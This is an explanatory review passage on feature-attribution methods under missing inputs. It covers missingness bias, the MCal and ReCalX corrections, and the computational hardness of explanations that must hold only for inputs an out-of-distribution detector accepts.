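### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

The term "missingness bias" comes from *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022), which compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with a small vision transformer on ImageNet photographs. A convolutional network slides filters across a complete grid of pixels, so a missing patch has to be filled with something, such as black. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each into a token that records its position, so researchers can drop the tokens for the patches they want to remove.

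As Jain and colleagues blacked out more patches, ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few classes unrelated to the image, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It seemed to be classifying the pattern of black squares. Once a quarter of the image was missing, most of its new predictions had little to do with the original ones. The vision transformer kept its original prediction much longer, and when its prediction did change, the new class was usually related, such as "sea slug" for a flatworm.

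They measured the skew by the entropy $H$ of the predicted class frequencies. If the model predicts all $m$ classes equally often on ordinary images, the divergence above is $\ln m - H$, so it rises as the entropy falls.

This bias made LIME's explanations depend heavily on the replacement colour. When Jain and colleagues explained the same ResNet-50 predictions using eight different colours, the highest-scoring patches overlapped little more than random choices would. They then tested how quickly the predictions changed as they removed the highest-scoring patches. For ResNet-50, removing random patches changed the predictions about as quickly. For the vision transformer, removing the patches from its own LIME explanations changed the predictions fastest, followed by removing those from the explanations of an identical network trained from another random seed.

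Training ResNet-50 on images with half of the patches removed largely fixed these problems, while the same training barely changed the vision transformer. Even with blacked-out pixels, the transformer had much less missingness bias than ResNet-50. Dropping tokens reduced the bias further, so it explains only part of the transformer's advantage.

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, offer a similar remedy for convolutional networks. They mask the intermediate activations as well as the input, so that the network processes only the visible part of the image. They also warn that the shape of the mask may reveal the class.

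### A linear correction to the outputs

The method of Sridhar and colleagues, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and works on its logits, the raw class scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. If $z$ is the list of logits for a masked input, MCal replaces it with

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

where $W$ is a matrix and $b$ is a list of constants. To fit them, the researchers take pairs of ordinary and masked inputs and use a standard cross-entropy loss. It is low when the corrected output for the masked input gives a high probability to the class that the network predicted for the ordinary one.

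Suppose a masked tumour scan gets a logit of 1 for "tumour" and 2 for "healthy", which makes the probability of a tumour 0.27. If the correction just adds 1.5 to every "tumour" logit, the logits become 2.5 and 2, and the probability rises to 0.62. A masked healthy scan with logits of $-1$ and 3 would still be classified as healthy. But a masked healthy scan with logits of 1 and 2 would be classified as a tumour, because MCal gives the same output for any two scans with the same logits.

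With $m$ classes, the correction has only $m^2 + m$ parameters. The brain scans have four classes (three types of tumour and no tumour), so they need 20. In one set of experiments that varied the amount of data, every fit took at most five seconds. ImageNet's 1,000 classes, however, would need about a million parameters. The researchers suggest avoiding overfitting when there are many classes by using regularisation or a simpler matrix that rescales each logit separately.

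The severity of the bias depends on how much of the input is missing, so the recommended remedy is to fit a separate correction for each masking rate and use the one closest to the input's rate.

### The comparison

Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets. A vision transformer classified brain scans, chest X-rays (CheXpert) and microscope images of breast tissue (BreakHis). Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, answered multiple-choice medical questions (MedQA and MedMCQA). XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, classified tables of patient data (PhysioNet, Breast Cancer and CTG). To remove parts of the input, the researchers blacked out image patches, replaced words with the string "UNKWORDS", and replaced table entries with the mean.

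They compared MCal with three other kinds of remedy:

- **Replacement:** mean pixel values for images, deleted tokens for text and mean values for tables.
- **Retraining:** fine-tuning the model on inputs where each feature is missing with probability 1/2.
- **Architecture:** making the network ignore missing patches or words, and using XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values.

The table shows missingness bias averaged over masking rates (lower is better):

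| Dataset | Uncorrected | Replacement | Retraining | Architecture | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.00067 | 0.140 | 0.00743 |
| CheXpert | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.0267 | 0.150 | 0.00882 |
| BreakHis | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.0219 | 0.154 | 0.00429 |
| MedQA | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.0268 | 0.00094 |
| MedMCQA | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.00901 |
| PhysioNet | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.00559 | 0.0814 | 0.00501 |
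| Breast Cancer | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.00568 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
| CTG | 0.106 | 0.0702 | 0.00661 | 0.285 | 0.00335 |

MCal had the lowest bias on every dataset except the brain scans, where retraining did better. For a two-class model that originally predicts each class half of the time, a bias of 0.118 corresponds to a shift to about 74/26. MCal's bias of 0.00743 corresponds to a split of about 56/44, and retraining's 0.00067 to about 52/48.

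The comparison between MCal and retraining isn't quite even, because MCal had a separate correction for each masking rate, while retraining produced a single model for all of them. The copies used for retraining were missing half of their features on average, but the image tests masked up to 15/16. When MCal used only one correction for all rates, it typically did worse than retraining. In longer training runs on the tabular data, either method could do better.

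We can conclude even less about replacement, because the experiment tested only its simplest forms. It didn't include input marginalisation or a generative model that fills in the missing part of a scan. On the tabular data, replacement and ordinary masking are both described as filling in the mean, yet their results differ by up to 0.042. Either the procedures differed in some way that isn't described, or the results vary a lot between runs. If the results vary that much, the small gap between MCal and retraining on PhysioNet may be due to chance.

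The architecture results are surprising because Jain and colleagues had succeeded by dropping tokens. Ignoring missing patches made the bias on brain scans slightly worse, and XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values more than doubled it on Breast Cancer and CTG. The scan result may be partly because "healthy" is the right answer when the tumour is hidden, whereas ImageNet has no class for an image whose object is hidden. Sridhar and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how the bias depends on the architecture and on how varied the data are.

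### Does less bias mean better explanations?

A model can have no missingness bias and still give wrong answers. Suppose 60% of scans show a tumour and we mask every scan completely. The best model would give "tumour" a probability of 0.6 every time. It would therefore always predict "tumour" and be right 60% of the time, but its missingness bias would be $\ln(1/0.6) \approx 0.51$. A model that ignores the scan and predicts "tumour" at random 60% of the time has no missingness bias, but is right only 52% of the time.

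MCal's loss compares predictions input by input, so it aims at more than matching class frequencies. But the results suggest that it restores those frequencies much better than it restores individual predictions. Missingness bias fell by more than 90% on every dataset, while Sridhar and colleagues describe the accuracy of corrected and uncorrected models as comparable across masking rates. They also write that the correction improved accuracy at every rate, but if both descriptions are fair, the improvement can't have been very large.

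In the multiple-choice questions, the classes are the answer options, so the bias may be little more than a preference for one letter when words are missing. Adding a constant to the other options' scores can remove that preference without helping the model answer the question.

They also tested the explanations on brain scans. MCal improved sufficiency for both LIME and SHAP. Comprehensiveness got worse, which they interpret as greater robustness. We would expect both changes from a model fitted to keep its prediction when patches are missing, whichever patches those are. As with Counterfactual Training, the model itself changed, so the scores don't show that the explanations became more accurate.

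In selected examples, LIME gave less weight to the borders of the scans after the correction. When the researchers also tried MCal with GPT-4o-mini on a question about a cancer drug, the word "hematuria" (blood in the urine), a characteristic sign of that drug's toxicity, became more important. They say medical experts would need to check such changes.

The theorem about MCal shows that the loss is a convex function of $W$ and $b$, so any local minimum is also a global one. Training can therefore find a correction that fits the data as well as any other of the form $Wz + b$. The theorem doesn't establish whether a linear correction is adequate or whether the resulting explanations are right.

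### Correcting the confidence instead

In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) found that masking can also seriously disturb a model's calibration. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct.

The standard correction, temperature scaling, divides all logits by a positive number $T$. If the logit for "tumour" is 2 higher than the logit for "healthy", the probability of a tumour is 0.88 with $T = 1$ and 0.73 with $T = 2$. Researchers normally choose $T$ using unmasked inputs. ReCalX, the method of Decker and colleagues, instead divides masking rates into ten ranges and fits a separate temperature for each. They used 200 validation examples per dataset, with ten masked copies of each example for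 every range.

The table gives the largest calibration error at any masking rate for ImageNet classifiers with blacked-out pixels:

| Model | Uncorrected | One temperature | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| Vision transformer | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

A single temperature fitted to ordinary images made the vision transformer worse. On tabular data, ReCalX reduced the largest error by 7% to 92%.

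Temperature scaling never changes which class has the highest logit. It would leave the brain scan classified as "healthy", only with a different confidence, so it can't reduce missingness bias as Sridhar and colleagues measure it. In their results, ordinary temperature scaling left the bias unchanged on the tabular datasets, but on MedMCQA the bias rose from 0.189 to 0.781. A positive temperature can't have caused that rise, so something else must have differed between the two measurements.

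The case for calibration rests on an exact formula. Let $f_S$ be the model's output when it sees only the features in $S$, and let $v(S)$ be the average fall in its cross-entropy loss compared with seeing nothing. If $Y$ is the true label and $P_Y$ gives the frequency of each label, then

$$v(S) = D_{\text{KL}}(P_Y \,\|\, f_\emptyset) + I(f_S, Y) - \text{CE}(f_S)$$

The first term measures how far the fully masked prediction is from the true label frequencies. The second is the information that $f_S$ carries about the label, and the third is the calibration error of $f_S$. If the model is perfectly calibrated at every masking level, only the second term remains. Changing the temperature does not change this information, so better calibration brings $v(S)$ closer to it.

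This formula concerns a feature's importance over the whole dataset. For the explanation of a single prediction, Decker and colleagues prove a bound on the mean squared difference between the actual scores $\phi$ of the $d$ features and the scores $\phi^*$ from a perfectly calibrated model. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\frac{1}{d}\|\phi - \phi^*\|^2 \le 2\,\text{CE}_{\max} + \sqrt{8 \ln(1/\delta)}$$

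where $\text{CE}_{\max}$ is the largest calibration error over all subsets. At 95% confidence, the last term alone is about 4.9. Shapley values of a probability lie between $-1$ and 1, so the squared difference can never exceed 4. The bound therefore tells us nothing in this case, even if the calibration error is zero.

The experiments give better support. On a dataset about electricity prices, Decker and colleagues removed the three features with the highest Shapley values and retrained the model. Its loss rose by 33% when they chose the features with ReCalX and by 24% when they chose them without it. Explanations also became less sensitive to tiny changes in the input. For LIME on the vision transformer, average sensitivity fell from 1.50 to 1.16. In an earlier paper, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025), they found that ReCalX brought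 explanations closer to the parts of a photograph that people considered important, though a classifier may use other parts.

Using different corrections for different masking rates can give credit to a feature that the network ignores. Suppose a network uses only the first of two features. "Tumour" leads by 2 logits when that feature is visible and by 0 when it isn't. With no correction, the Shapley values are 0.38 and 0. Now suppose the correction sets the temperature to 1 when both features are visible and 2 when one is missing. Revealing the second feature after the first changes the temperature, so the probability of "tumour" rises from 0.73 to 0.88 although the logits stay the same. The Shapley values become 0.31 and 0.07. MCal can have the same effect when it uses a separate correction for each rate.

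## Explaining with an out-of-distribution detector: the hardness results

Correcting a model's outputs on masked inputs may make them less misleading, but the explanation still depends on inputs that could never occur. A more direct remedy is to ignore such inputs, so that an explanation only has to hold for inputs that pass a realism test. The test can be a list of known rules or a trained out-of-distribution detector. Most of the proofs about this remedy concern how much computation it takes.

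### Ruling out impossible inputs

Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, study the case where the rules are known. In their example, a company uses a classifier to choose which computer science graduates to interview. Its four yes/no features are whether the graduate took Logic, Knowledge Representation, Probability and Artificial Intelligence (AI). The university has three rules. Every student must take Probability or Logic, AI requires Probability, and Knowledge Representation requires AI or Logic.

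The classifier accepts a student who took Probability and AI but neither of the other courses. If we ignore the rules, the only sufficient reason is "Probability, AI and no Logic". Probability is needed because the classifier would reject someone who took AI alone, but no such student can exist, since AI requires Probability. Once we rule out impossible students, the reason shrinks to "AI and no Logic".

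Gorji and Rubin prove that every sufficient reason that ignores the rules contains one that takes them into account, so taking the rules into account never makes the shortest reason longer. Existing algorithms for ordinary sufficient reasons can find the ones that take the rules into account if the classifier is first changed to give every impossible input the same prediction as the input being explained. An impossible input can then never be a counterexample.

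It might seem more natural to make the classifier reject impossible students, but this has the opposite effect. For an accepted student who took only Logic and Knowledge Representation, the three options give these reasons:

| What the classifier does with impossible students | Sufficient reason |
|---|---|
| Accepts them all | Knowledge Representation |
| Treats them as before | Logic, Knowledge Representation |
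| Rejects them all | Logic, Knowledge Representation, no AI |

They also tried this on a decision tree that predicts recovery from a head injury, using data on 6,945 patients. The tree has a yes/no feature for each of seven age groups, and the rule is that exactly one of them is true. For one patient, the path through the tree had five conditions. The ordinary sufficient reason had four: two examination findings, not being in age group 6 and not being in age group 7. With the rule, "age group 1" could replace the two negative conditions. The new reason is shorter but applies to fewer patients.

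### Valid reasons that mislead

Rules can also produce valid reasons that have little to do with how the model works. Gorji and Rubin trained another decision tree to predict from the final board of a noughts-and-crosses game whether X had won. Given the rule that players take turns, one sufficient reason for "X won" was that three particular squares were empty and O was in a fourth. This is correct, because O can't have completed a line on such a board and a draw would have filled every square. But the reason doesn't mention any square where X played.

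Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, call such reasons superfluous. Suppose a model uses only $x_1$, and $x_2$ is always 1 when $x_1$ is 1. For the input $(0,0)$, "$x_2 = 0$" is a sufficient reason because it implies that $x_1 = 0$, even though the model ignores $x_2$. One input can have a huge number of these reasons. Suppose a model uses one feature, and the rules make that feature 1 exactly when at least ten of twenty others are 1. An input of all 1s then has 184,756 superfluous reasons of ten features each.

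They discard a reason if another one covers all the same possible inputs and more. In the small example, "$x_1 = 0$" covers $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$, while "$x_2 = 0$" covers only $(0,0)$, so only the first remains. This doesn't help if two features always agree, because the reasons based on them then cover the same inputs. The strictest version of their method keeps just one of these reasons, and it could be the one based on the feature the model ignores.

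Looking for the widest coverage also makes the problem harder. Checking whether a set of features is a sufficient reason is coNP-complete for classifiers in general. Checking that no other reason has wider coverage is $\Pi_2^P$-complete. The class $\Pi_2^P$ contains the complements of the problems in $\Sigma_2^P$, and its problems involve deciding whether every choice has a suitable reply. With $n$ features, $n$ of these coverage checks are enough to find a reason with the widest coverage.

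Cooper and Amgoud also propose a version that takes much less computation, in which a reason only has to hold for the $m$ rows of a dataset. Finding a subset-minimal reason then takes time proportional to at most $mn^2$, and finding one with the widest coverage takes at most $m^2n^2$, even if the classifier is a black box. But reasons for different predictions can conflict. If the dataset has no platypus, "feeds its young milk" can be a sufficient reason for classifying a mouse as a mammal, and "lays eggs" for classifying an eagle as a non-mammal, even though a platypus does both.

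### Replacing the rules with a detector

Few datasets come with a complete list of rules, and nobody could write one that separates images of handwritten digits from all other images. Amir and colleagues therefore assume that a second model does this job. Their context indicator $\pi$ outputs 1 for inputs it accepts as in-distribution and 0 for the rest. An aligned explanation only has to hold over the inputs that $\pi$ accepts. A set $S$ is an aligned sufficient reason if

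$$\forall z:\quad \pi(x_S;\, z_{\bar S}) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; f(x_S;\, z_{\bar S}) = f(x)$$

and an aligned contrastive reason if

$$\exists z:\quad \pi(x_{\bar S};\, z_S) = 1 \;\text{ and }\; f(x_{\bar S};\, z_S) \neq f(x)$$

They study three queries about models with yes/no features and yes/no predictions:

- **Smallest sufficient reason:** is there an aligned sufficient reason with at most $k$ features?
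- **Smallest contrastive reason:** is there an aligned contrastive reason with at most $k$ features?
- **Counting completions:** if only the features in $S$ can change, how many of the resulting inputs does $\pi$ accept and $f$ classify differently from $x$?

For all three queries, an altered input matters only if it changes the prediction and the detector accepts it. Amir and colleagues use this shared structure to prove theorems that apply to every query of this form.

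The explanation depends on the quality of the detector. The lender in the earlier example approves anyone who has an income and either rents or owns a home, and real applicants always do exactly one of the two. With a perfect detector, "has an income" is an aligned sufficient reason for approving a renter. If the detector wrongly accepts people who neither rent nor own, the reason must also include "rents". This reason is longer than necessary, but it still guarantees approval for every real applicant who meets it.

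The opposite mistake, rejecting inputs that are in distribution, is worse. Suppose the detector wrongly rejects everyone without an income, and every renter it accepts is approved. "Rents" is then an aligned sufficient reason for approval, although the lender would refuse a real renter with no income. In the extreme case, a detector that accepts only $x$ makes the empty set a sufficient reason for any prediction.

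### As hard as explaining the detector

A detector that accepts every input has no effect, so answering aligned queries is at least as hard as answering ordinary ones about the same type of classifier. Amir and colleagues also prove that aligned queries are at least as hard as ordinary queries about models of the detector's type, even if the classifier is very simple.

The proof turns any ordinary query about such a model into an aligned query. Suppose we want to explain the output of a function $h$, of the same type as the detector, on an input $x$:

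1. Choose a classifier $f$ that accepts $x$ and rejects every other input.
2. Choose a detector $\pi$ that accepts exactly the inputs where $h$ gives a different answer from $h(x)$. If $h(x) = 0$, this is $h$ itself. If $h(x) = 1$, it is the negation of $h$.
3. Ask the aligned query about $f$ and $\pi$ at $x$.

Every input except $x$ changes the prediction of $f$, so only the detector determines which altered inputs matter. The inputs that matter are exactly those that change the output of $h$. The aligned query therefore has the same answer as the ordinary query about $h$, so a fast method for aligned queries could also explain $h$ quickly.

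For example, let $h$ accept an input if at least two of its three features are 1, and let $x = (1,1,1)$. Any two features are a sufficient reason for $h(x) = 1$. In the aligned version, $f$ accepts only $(1,1,1)$, and the detector $\pi$ accepts inputs with at most one 1. If we fix the first two features, the only possible inputs are $(1,1,1)$ and $(1,1,0)$. The detector rejects both, so no input it accepts can change the prediction, and the two features are an aligned sufficient reason. If we fix only the first feature, the detector accepts $(1,0,0)$, for which $f$ gives a different prediction, so one feature isn't enough.

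The proof requires classifiers that can single out one input and detectors that are easy to negate. The printed theorem swaps these two conditions, but the appendix and the proof use them as described here. The swap doesn't affect the results for particular models, because decision diagrams, perceptrons and neural networks all satisfy both conditions.

Another oddity is that the detector in this proof always rejects $x$, the input being explained. A neural detector can easily be modified to accept $x$ too, and every answer stays the same because $x$ can't change its own prediction. This repair doesn't work in general for a linear detector, because the accepted region may no longer have a linear boundary once $x$ is added.

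### Simple models lose their advantage

Amir and colleagues apply the theorem to two models that people often consider interpretable. A free binary decision diagram is like a decision tree whose branches can merge again, and no path tests the same feature twice. A perceptron is a linear classifier, which accepts an input if a weighted sum of its features exceeds a threshold. The table shows what happens when the detector is a neural network with ReLU units:

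| Query | Decision diagram alone | Decision diagram, neural detector | Perceptron alone | Perceptron, neural detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest contrastive reason | Polynomial | NP-complete | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | Polynomial | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| Counting completions | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

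With a neural detector, both models are as hard to explain as a neural network. If the classifier is already a neural network, adding the detector doesn't change the complexity class of any of the three queries. The detector therefore matters most to people who chose a simple model because it was easy to explain.

For a decision tree that distinguishes images of 0 from images of 1, finding a subset-minimal sufficient reason takes polynomial time without a detector. With a neural detector, even checking whether one set of pixels is a sufficient reason requires determining whether the network accepts any completion that the tree classifies differently. Because this depends on the network, it can be hard however small the tree is.

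The classifier in the proof accepts a single input, and the detector can be any neural network. The theorem therefore shows that no fast algorithm works for every such pair unless P equals NP, but it doesn't show that a decision tree and a detector trained on the same data are hard to explain.

### Merging the classifier and the detector

Amir and colleagues call a type of model self-aligned if, for any classifier $f$ and detector $\pi$ of that type, we can quickly build a model $g$ of the same type whose ordinary explanations match the aligned explanations of $f$. For self-aligned types, an aligned query is no harder than an ordinary one.

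They build $g$ by giving every input that the detector rejects the same prediction as $x$:

$$g = \begin{cases} f \text{ or not } \pi & \text{if } f(x) = 1 \\ f \text{ and } \pi & \text{if } f(x) = 0 \end{cases}$$

This is how Gorji and Rubin dealt with impossible students. Neural networks are self-aligned because we can run the model and the detector side by side and combine their outputs in extra layers, which gives a single network. A program that finds ordinary sufficient reasons for neural networks could therefore find aligned ones by working on the merged network, though that network is larger and probably takes longer to verify.

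Decision trees are self-aligned too. To build "$f$ and $\pi$", we replace each accepting leaf of $f$ with a copy of $\pi$ and skip any test that the path has already made. The size of the new tree is at most about the product of the two original sizes.

Amir and colleagues claim the same for decision diagrams, but their proof doesn't work when branches merge. Two paths can follow different outcomes of the same test and then reach the same node in the copy of $\pi$. If that node repeats the test, no single way of skipping it is right for both paths. Giving each path its own copy of the node solves this, but it can make the diagram exponentially larger.

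No other construction can work for decision diagrams unless P equals NP. The proof takes any logical formula made of clauses such as "A or B or not C" and uses a separate feature for every occurrence of a variable. One small diagram can check that every clause is true, and another can check that all occurrences of the same variable agree, without either having to test a feature twice. If the first is the classifier and the second is the detector, an input that the classifier rejects has an aligned contrastive reason exactly when the formula can be satisfied. Deciding whether it can be satisfied is NP-complete, whereas ordinary contrastive reasons for decision diagrams are easy to find. The results in the table still hold, because they concern neural detectors.

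### Two perceptrons are harder than one

Amir and colleagues prove with a similar argument that perceptrons aren't self-aligned either, unless P equals NP. The smallest contrastive reason for a single perceptron is easy to find. We rank the features by how far changing each one would move the weighted sum towards the other side of the threshold, then change them in that order until the prediction changes.

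A perceptron detector makes this NP-complete, because the two models together can encode subset-sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. Let each number be the weight of one feature, and start with every feature equal to 1. The classifier accepts an input if the weights of the features equal to 1 add up to at most the target, and the detector accepts it if they add up to at least the target. To change the prediction to "accept" with an input the detector also accepts, we have to set features to 0 so that the remaining numbers add up to exactly the target.

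Suppose the numbers are 3, 5, 8 and 9 and the target is 12. The total is 25, so the classifier rejects the input. Without a detector, we could switch off 8 and 9, and the classifier would accept the remaining total of 8. But the detector rejects that input because its total is below 12. The only change that works is to switch off 5 and 8, which leaves $3 + 9 = 12$.

In the published version of this construction, the detector rejects a total that equals the target. Lowering its threshold by 1/4 fixes this, since all the numbers are integers. The corrected version also shows that it is NP-complete to decide whether any aligned contrastive reason exists, whatever its size.

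This hardness depends on very large or very precise weights. If the weights are small whole numbers, we can go through the features one at a time and record which pairs of totals are possible for the classifier and the detector, along with the fewest changes needed to reach each pair. This takes polynomial time because there are few possible totals. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) reports a similar effect for models that add up a separate function of each feature. When each feature has only a few possible values, counting completions is #P-complete in general, but efficient if the weights are small whole numbers.

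### How far the theorems reach

The results concern exact answers in the worst case, and less demanding questions can be easier. We can find a subset-minimal aligned sufficient reason, rather than the smallest one, by freeing the features one at a time, which takes one check per feature. The argument from verified explanations still applies, because freeing another feature can only add to the inputs that the detector accepts. With a neural detector, though, each check can be a coNP-complete problem.

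Random sampling works well for estimating averages over all completions, but it is less useful with a strict detector. Suppose the detector accepts one random completion in a million. Using 10,000 accepted completions to estimate what share keep the prediction would then take about 10 billion runs of the detector. A generative model that proposes realistic completions could avoid most of these runs, but the estimate would then also depend on how often the model proposes each completion.

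The theorems also assume yes/no features. Amir and colleagues note that some of their results extend to any discrete features, but *Additive Models Explained* shows that the type of feature can change a problem's complexity. In additive models whose components are neural networks, finding the smallest contrastive reason takes polynomial time if each feature has a short list of possible values, but is NP-complete if the features are continuous. In additive models with smooth components, continuous features can instead make a problem easier. Deciding whether a feature is redundant is coNP-complete when each feature has a short list of possible values, but takes polynomial time when the features are continuous.

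None of those results involve a detector. But an additive model with yes/no features is a linear classifier, since any function of such a feature takes only two values. The subset-sum argument applies to these models too, so a linear detector is enough to make finding their smallest contrastive reasons NP-complete.

The restriction to yes/no features matters less for neural networks, because the $\Sigma_2^P$-completeness result in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* covers continuous inputs. The aligned version must be at least as hard, because it includes the unaligned problem as the case where the detector accepts every input.

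### Can anyone learn the detector?

Amir and colleagues take the detector as given, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. They allow $\pi$ to approximate the real data, but an explanation is then guaranteed only for inputs that $\pi$ accepts. We therefore need to know whether a good detector can be learned from data.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study this question mathematically. A learning algorithm $A$ sees only a sample $S$ of $n$ in-distribution examples. It has to produce a model that classifies in-distribution inputs correctly and recognises OOD inputs. Let $R_D(h)$ be the average error of a model $h$ when the test inputs come from a mixture $D$ of both kinds. Detection is learnable for a given collection of mixtures if some algorithm satisfies

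$$\mathbb{E}_S\Bigl[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_h R_D(h)\Bigr] \le \epsilon(n)$$

for every $D$ in the collection, where $\epsilon(n)$ falls to zero as $n$ grows. With enough data, the algorithm must therefore come close to the best available model whatever the OOD inputs turn out to be.

Fang and colleagues prove that this is impossible if in-distribution and OOD inputs can overlap freely. For example, suppose the in-distribution inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 90% of test inputs are OOD. If the OOD inputs all lie in one half of that range, the best detector rejects that half. The training data are the same whichever half it is, so no algorithm can do well in both cases.

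Even if in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs never overlap, detection isn't always learnable. Fang and colleagues prove that, in this setting, fully connected neural networks can learn it if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The yes/no features that Amir and colleagues study meet this condition, but this guarantees little in practice. A detector could accept only the inputs in its training data, and with enough data it would see every possible in-distribution input. But 30 yes/no features give about a billion possible inputs. If all of them were in-distribution and equally likely, a detector that had memorised a million examples would still reject 99.9% of real inputs. Rejecting real inputs is the more harmful kind of mistake, because the explanation would then have no guarantee for most of them.

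Detection is learnable in some cases, such as when OOD images clearly differ from the in-distribution ones in content and style. Many counterfactual inputs are harder to separate, since a photograph with a small region replaced has nearly the same content and style as the original. Fang and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker requirement, non-uniform learnability. Uniform learnability requires one amount of data to be enough in every case, whereas non-uniform learnability lets the amount vary.

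The impossibility theorems of Fang and colleagues concern missing information, not computational difficulty. In the example with overlapping inputs, either of the best detectors would be a simple threshold at 0.5, but the data don't determine which one to use, and a more complex model wouldn't help. Amir and colleagues cite an earlier version of this work as evidence that OOD detection is computationally hard, and conclude that detectors may need to be more complex than the classifiers they accompany. It is plausible that realistic images need a complex detector, but these theorems don't prove it.

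### What later work has added

Amir and colleagues noted in 2024 that the complexity of the OOD problem still needed thorough study. The most direct follow-up since then has been a survey by Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*. A semifactual explanation describes a change that leaves the prediction the same, as in "even if you had earned less, you would have been approved." The survey treats the smallest sufficient reason as one version of this idea.

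Nearly all the survey's results on plausible explanations, meaning those that a detector accepts, come from Amir and colleagues. The survey adds one result, that finding the smallest plausible counterfactual explanation is NP-complete for an ensemble of ReLU networks. This follows directly from the earlier theorem, because such an ensemble can be written as a single network.

The survey's main new theorems concern approximation, and they don't involve a detector. Artelt and colleagues consider a common way of searching for a counterfactual explanation $x'$, which minimises

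$$\ell(h(x'), y) + \lambda\, \theta(x, x')$$

Here $\ell$ penalises the distance between the model's output and the desired output $y$, $\theta$ penalises the change from $x$ to $x'$, and $\lambda$ balances the two. They prove that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value within a factor of $2^{p(n)}$ of the minimum, where $n$ is the size of the model and $p$ is any polynomial. This holds for neural networks with one hidden layer, averages of decision trees and nearest-neighbour models, all with yes/no features. It must also hold when explanations have to satisfy a detector, since a detector that accepts everything leaves the problem unchanged.

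The factor of $2^{p(n)}$ comes from the model built in the proof, which outputs 0 if the input satisfies a logical formula and an enormous number otherwise. Any input that doesn't satisfy the formula is therefore an extremely bad approximation, so an algorithm that finds a good one has to solve the formula. In practice, someone explaining a trained classifier usually has real examples that it assigns to the desired class. Each of these is a realistic counterfactual explanation, though it may be very different from $x$. The hard part is finding a close one. For ReLU networks with $n$ neurons, a 2018 result by Weng and colleagues, cited by Artelt and colleagues, rules out fast algorithms that guarantee a distance much better than about $\ln n$ times the minimum.

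Amir and colleagues suggested replacing the detector with a probability distribution. Marzouk and colleagues did so for Shapley values, and Bassan and colleagues for probabilistic reasons. In Cooper and Amgoud's dataset version, a subset-minimal reason that holds for every matching row is easy to find. Probabilistic reasons allow a share of exceptions, which sounds less demanding, but surprisingly this makes the task NP-hard for neural networks.

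Several versions of the problem remain open. Artelt and colleagues note that general results for continuous features are largely missing, and call for average-case rather than worst-case studies. They also found no complexity results for explanations that respect cause and effect. A detector can't ensure that an explanation does so, because it checks only whether the new input is realistic. For example, it might accept an applicant with an extra university degree and the same age, since many such people exist, even though this applicant would be several years older on finishing the degree.
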